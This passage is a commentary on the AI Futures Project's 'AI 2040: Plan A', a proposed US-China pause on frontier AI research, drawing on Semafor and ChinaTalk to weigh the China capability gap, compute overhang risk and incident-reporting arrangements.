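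The AI Futures Project, the research group Kokotajlo heads, would begin with a pause. In its *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Semafor's *View* describes it, the United States and China cooperate to stop frontier research for a couple of years while they build safeguards. Existing AI would keep spreading through the economy, and Semafor's columnist thinks it could support years of growth. If the two countries can't agree, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

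Semafor's columnist compares the plan to a fairy tale because it needs world leaders to set aside politics and greed. ChinaTalk is less worried about the United States slowing down alone. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't copy American methods and learn from American models. An American slowdown would give them less to copy, so it could hold the world at one capability level for somewhat longer than the present gap suggests, though nowhere near the many years Lifland wants.

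Plan A would leave more time to learn from current models than any other proposal, and far more people would be using them by the end. It also carries the greatest risk of an overhang. Semafor notes that spreading existing AI takes more data centres, and a company could later use many of them to train a much stronger model. After two years of studying models at the current level, people would still have no experience with more capable ones, so ending the pause gradually matters as much as the pause itself.

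The terms of the deal would determine who saw the failures during those two years. Inspectors looking for forbidden training runs would learn little about how the permitted models go wrong. The United States and China took steps in September towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If a deal required both countries to report ordinary failures on it as well as emergencies, engineers in each country could learn from the failures of models used in the other.
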